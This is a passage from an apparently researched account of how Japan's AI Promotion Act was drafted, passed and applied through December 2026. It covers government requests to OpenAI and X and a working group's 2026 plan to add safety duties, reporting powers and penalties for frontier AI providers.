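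新経済連盟, the federation of internet and technology companies led by Hiroshi Mikitani, was closer to the government. In its written opinion, *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), it supported a system that promotes innovation and said it was urgent to remove companies' worries about safety. According to the secretariat's summary of comments, it also objected to penalties, which it thought could discourage research.

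Officials gave most comments a standard reply, saying that they had noted the opinion and expected it to inform future policy. They answered the demand for penalties more fully but did not propose any. They added the criminal cases to show that existing law already worked, and gave examples of what the guidance might contain, such as steps to reduce harmful output and suitable transparency about training data. They also pointed to the group's statement that the government should consider whether AI that threatens life, property or national security needs rules.

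Other additions covered AI's value for scientific discovery, retraining for workers, and some countries' labelling requirements for AI content. Officials also had to update the section on the United States because President Trump had revoked the October 2023 executive order on 20 January, three days before the consultation closed. This ended the American reporting requirements that the February 2024 outline had used to show that Japan was falling behind.

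When the members met on 4 February, the secretariat told them that the changes did not alter the substance. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the summary of that meeting, records no objection to the final text. The secretariat was right about the recommendations, but there were two smaller edits. The draft had said that laws "without regulation" have some effect on companies, and the final text changed this to laws "without penalties", which is clearer about what the group meant. The closing appeal for a model legal system also gained a reference to human-centred values.

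One member said at the meeting that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could outweigh short-term innovation. Another wanted independent audits of the central body's decisions where secrecy prevented publication. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, said he aimed to submit a bill during the current session of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

### How outsiders read the report

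Early news coverage focused on incidents. The Japan Times (2024) reported on 26 December that the panel wanted a law to get AI developers to cooperate when serious problems occurred. Two months later, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, linked the report to a wider retreat from regulation in the United States and Europe. According to the text republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), Japan was "hitting the brakes" and had set out a very different vision from that of two earlier Japanese reports.

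The interim report scaled back the plans for large developers. It has no counterpart to the high-impact, high-risk developers whom the AI Strategy Team had singled out in May 2024. But much of the retreat had already happened by May, since the team's paper contained no fines for developers and only proposed to consider a law. Japan was also about to pass its first statute on AI. Ichikawa (2025), a later CSIS paper, lists the interim report and the bill together in a timeline under the heading "Period of AI Act".

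### The bill behind the consultation

Officials were drafting that statute while the public was still commenting on the report. The evidence comes from briefing papers that the Cabinet Office's science and innovation secretariat wrote for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau. Scanned copies are on a Japanese lawyer's website, and it is unclear how the lawyer obtained them. The covers are dated December 2024, January 2025 and 20 January 2025. The contents fit the public record, including the title of the later Act. The December paper gives no day, so it may date from before or after the draft report's adoption on 26 December.

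The December paper already outlined the bill, with a basic plan and a headquarters under the prime minister, and included a request for a cabinet decision in late February. Prime Minister Ishiba announced the headquarters on 26 December, before the consultation had begun. By January the officials had drafted 28 articles, and the draft's table of contents had no chapter on penalties. Comments could still have changed details, but adding a system of duties and fines would have meant starting again about five weeks before the planned cabinet decision.

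The papers also show that the officials saw the bill mainly as a law to promote AI. They modelled it on a 2014 act that promotes health and medical research. They argued for a new statute because Japan's basic law on science covered only research, its basic law on the digital society covered only the use of information, and neither dealt with national security. They also argued that AI moves from research to use so quickly that one plan and one headquarters should cover the whole process. Proper development and use came third among four principles, after national capability and the integration of research with use. The December paper included the investigation of harm as one item in a provision on research and surveys.

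The most important difference between the two main papers is in the duties of companies. In December the officials described a duty for businesses to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. In January they described a further duty in Article 7, under which businesses "must" cooperate with national and local government measures, while research institutions and the public would only have to make an effort to do so. The officials defined these businesses broadly enough to include anyone who develops or provides AI products. The duty to cooperate provided a legal basis for the cooperation that the group had recommended, but the officials justified it by the role of businesses in bringing research into everyday use, not by safety.

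By 20 January, three days before the consultation closed, the officials were discussing individual words in the draft. In a paper of that date, they answered questions from an earlier review, such as why the draft referred to measures "for" promoting AI in some places and "concerning" its promotion in others. They chose "concerning" because it also covered supporting measures. The government submitted the bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025.

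## The AI Promotion Act: passage, provisions and use up to December 2026

The lower house passed the AI bill in April 2025, and the upper house passed it on 28 May. The governing coalition needed opposition votes in the lower house because it had lost its majority there in October 2024. The cabinet committee of each house attached a supplementary resolution, a non-binding statement of how the government should apply the law.

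The lower house committee's resolution of 24 April has 15 items, and the upper house committee's resolution of 27 May has 20. Both committees asked for research on AI alignment, which they described as making AI work in line with human ethics, values and goals. To address deepfake pornography, especially when it uses images of children, they wanted strict enforcement of existing laws, protection for victims, and stronger efforts to get websites to delete illegal material. The upper house committee also wanted to make it easier for victims to file criminal complaints.

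Other items dealt with the Act's lack of penalties. Both committees told the government to consider effective measures against companies that ignore its guidance, and the upper house committee specifically mentioned foreign companies. If new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, the government was to consider regulation in proportion to the risk. The committees also warned the government not to demand too much disclosure, and asked it to accept reports under the Hiroshima process wherever domestic law required similar ones.

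### What the Act requires

The Act has 28 articles and supplementary provisions. Part of it came into force on 4 June 2025 and the rest on 1 September. The government's English version is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

Article 2 defines AI-related technology as technology for artificially replacing human cognition, inference and judgement, together with the information systems that use it. This definition seems to cover both spam filters and frontier models. The Act has no separate category for large or high-risk systems.

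The principles in Article 3 put national capability, industrial competitiveness and security ahead of proper use, as the officials' drafts had done. The paragraph on proper use lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as dangers, and calls for transparency in how people develop and use AI. Rights holders had asked for more during the consultation. The Act mentions their concern but does not require developers to disclose training data.

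The drafts' rule that businesses "must cooperate" with government measures stayed in Article 7. Two other articles give the government its means of influencing companies, and both follow the interim report closely:

- Article 13 has the government issue guidelines in line with international norms.
- Article 16 has it collect information on AI trends, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed people's rights, and then give guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures".

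Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet must approve and the prime minister must publish. Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters to draft the plan and coordinate the ministries. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from public bodies, and can ask anyone else for help where "particularly necessary". Article 2 of the supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working and act on the results, but sets no date.

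A company that refuses to answer questions under Article 16 probably breaches its duty to cooperate, but the Act attaches no consequence to that. Officials cannot fine it, inspect its premises or order it to answer. They can still use other laws, such as the penal code, if the conduct itself is illegal.

The Act also contains no express power to name a company publicly. The government might argue that naming falls under providing information or "other necessary measures", but that would be its own interpretation. The summary of the Act in Cabinet Office slides from November 2025 lists guidance, advice and information for businesses, but not naming. In the same summary, officials defended the Act as an addition to the penal code and sectoral laws, as a way to promote innovation while dealing with risk, and as a model for the world.

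The EU AI Act is much stricter. It bans some uses of AI and sets binding duties for others. Binding duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

### The guidelines and two basic plans

The headquarters created an Expert Panel on AI Strategy in September 2025 to advise on the law's use. Matsuo chaired this panel too, and the summary of its first meeting lists five other former members of the study group: Ikegai, Naganuma, Murakami, Fukuoka and Harayama.

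On 19 December 2025 the headquarters adopted the guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI that Article 13 requires. They rely on voluntary action, like the older AI Guidelines for Business, which remained in use. In August 2026 another group of experts began revising the list of risks in the older guidelines. It had met three times by late October, but the secretariat kept its own papers private each time, according to *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026) ("Working group on AI risks moves to a draft classification after three meetings"), from the small Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

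The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan four days after the headquarters adopted the guidelines. The plan's slogan was "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI". The government presented its own use of AI as an example to the country, with a generative AI service called GENAI for 180,000 government employees. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026) is dated 14 July, less than seven months after the first plan. The government intends to revise the plan every year.

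The second plan is still mostly about promotion. In it, the government admits that Japan had fallen further behind other countries in AI use and private investment by 2025. The government wants to concentrate on AI built for particular industries and on AI that controls machines, such as robots and self-driving cars. Labour shortages are the main reason. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working time by 17.2 per cent, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

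The plan gives more attention to risk than the Act, largely because of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human help. The government worried about agents that find and attack software vulnerabilities on their own, and about chains of malfunctions that cause large failures. It promised to use Article 16 in "a more agile manner", to keep reviewing the Act, and to expand advice services for people harmed by AI. It also promised to examine who should be liable when an AI system causes damage, and to write guidance on the unauthorised use of people's voices, one of the gaps in protection that Fukuoka had described to the study group.

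Japan AISI, which the Act does not mention, has a larger role in the plan. The government wants the institute to:

- evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, including their cyberattack abilities
- collect and share information about vulnerabilities and incidents
- help write guidelines and standards, including for AI agents
- pass its findings to the ministries, so that they can improve their own rules

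The government promised to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute and hire more technical specialists, but the plan sets no staffing target. New staff would solve only part of the problem, because the institute still cannot demand access to a model.

The federation 新経済連盟, which had supported the interim report, complained that the consultation on the second plan lasted less than a week. It had made a similar complaint about the December guidelines, and asked for about a month. Short consultations matter more in a system that depends on voluntary cooperation, because companies have to understand and accept guidance that nobody can force them to follow.

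### Requests to OpenAI and X

The government's best-known interventions so far are requests to two American companies. In 2025 it asked one of them, OpenAI, to improve its video generator, Sora, because users were making videos that closely resembled Japanese anime.

The request to X concerned more serious harm, as users of Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's social media platform, were turning pictures of real people into fake sexual images. On 16 January 2026 the government said the Cabinet Office had asked X to act and to report its plan. If nothing improved, the government might issue guidance under the AI law, according to *JAPAN CALLS ON X TO TAKE MEASURES AGAINST AI-GENERATED SEXUALISED IMAGES* (2026), a Kyodo report carried by the Malaysian news agency Bernama.

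Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that X had not replied by that day. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government would examine every option, including legal measures. X told governments generally that it removes serious violations such as child abuse material and non-consensual nudity. Removal deals with images after they are posted, but the Japanese government also wanted to stop Grok from making them.

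This should have been a favourable case for Article 16, because the victims and the tool were easy to identify and the company had tens of millions of users in Japan and a reputation to protect. But the government started with a request, and the next step it mentioned under the AI law was guidance. X could have ignored both. Several other governments were investigating X at the same time, so a change in Grok would be weak evidence of the Japanese law's effect.

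### The move towards penalties

By the autumn of 2026 the government was preparing to amend the Act. In May a section heading in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published by the ruling party, 自由民主党, had already called for a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". In October the Cabinet Office set up a working group on the legal system under the expert panel, because of growing concern that highly capable AI might endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. On 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that the government was reviewing the Act.

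Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member working group. Three of the members, Ikegai, Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, had helped write the February 2024 outline of a binding law. Naganuma of Keidanren is also a member, as is Yosuke Okada, chief executive of ABEJA, which had told the study group that sectoral laws, general laws and guidelines were enough.

At the first meeting, on 28 October, members discussed where Article 16 falls short. One said that voluntary information gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another pointed out that the article applies only once an infringement has happened, and asked whether the government should be able to demand reports when harm is only likely. Sectoral laws did not fill the gap, because they apply close to the point of use and do not regulate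 how models are developed and tested. 日本時事新聞's report of 12 November, which draws on the Cabinet Office's papers, does not name the members who made these comments.

Other members were more cautious. They did not want an AI law to deal with every risk, since data protection law and sectoral laws already handled many of them. They thought that companies unsure whether a rule applied to them would hold back, and that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad. The group also discussed models with public weights but no identifiable developer.

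Officials presented a first draft on 11 November, and an outline followed on 18 November. The outline discloses that the government had made inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. It does not identify the companies or the inquiries, so it doesn't show how common refusals were or whether X was involved. But it supports the account of the member who told the study group that foreign companies lost interest once they heard that the guidelines carried no penalty.

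According to 日本時事新聞's follow-up of 19 November, the outline would add five things to the law:

1. a duty to take measures that keep AI safe
2. a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the government to demand reports
3. powers to recommend and then order safety measures
4. penalties for breaking the reporting duty or an order
5. a larger role for Japan AISI

These rules would apply only to providers of AI that could be central to serious harm, such as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or major disruption from unexpected behaviour. All other AI would stay under existing laws and guidelines. The group called it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promotion. A company that only builds another provider's model into its product would probably have lighter duties. Foreign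 services would fall under the law once people in Japan used them to a certain extent.

The group described the penalties as indirect, because a company that neglected safety would be punished only if it then defied the government. The outline is not quite consistent about when a company would become liable. The list of provisions ties penalties to the reporting duty and to orders, while the explanation also mentions companies that ignore a recommendation. This matters to a company that disagrees with officials about what safety requires. An order would normally come after a recommendation, so the company would have more time to argue if ignoring a recommendation were not punishable.

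The group had not chosen a threshold for the models it wanted to cover. Its papers compare the EU's threshold with the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California and other American states. One member expected models to need less computation over time to reach a given ability, and wanted tests of what models can do in addition to a computation threshold. Such tests would make the law depend heavily on Japan AISI's evaluations.

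The working group heard from six companies on 11 November, and the published submissions clearly disagree. Anthropic called voluntary efforts by AI companies insufficient. It supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, and wanted one evaluation and one report to count in every country. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before a model's release. It wanted any reporting duty to cover mainly incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to protect trade secrets and to apply the law regardless of where a provider or its servers are located.

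Google's limit would keep reporting simple, but the government would learn of a danger only after it had harmed people in Japan, one of the weaknesses the working group found in Article 16. Anthropic's proposal would give earlier warning. It would also be less work for a company that already writes similar reports for other governments, so a large developer's support is weak evidence that smaller ones could manage it.

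On 27 November officials outlined a draft bill, which the government wants to finalise early and submit to the Diet. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) mentions on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about 628,000 dollars) and up to a year in prison. Those figures come from a small technology site and need confirmation. If they are right, the largest fine would be trivial for a leading developer, and the inspections and the threat of prison would matter more.

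The government is also loosening other rules. Its regulatory reform council has begun work on removing obstacles to AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to allow wider use of AI, Ziegler (2026) reported on 5 December in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Japan plans sweeping legal reforms for the use of artificial intelligence").
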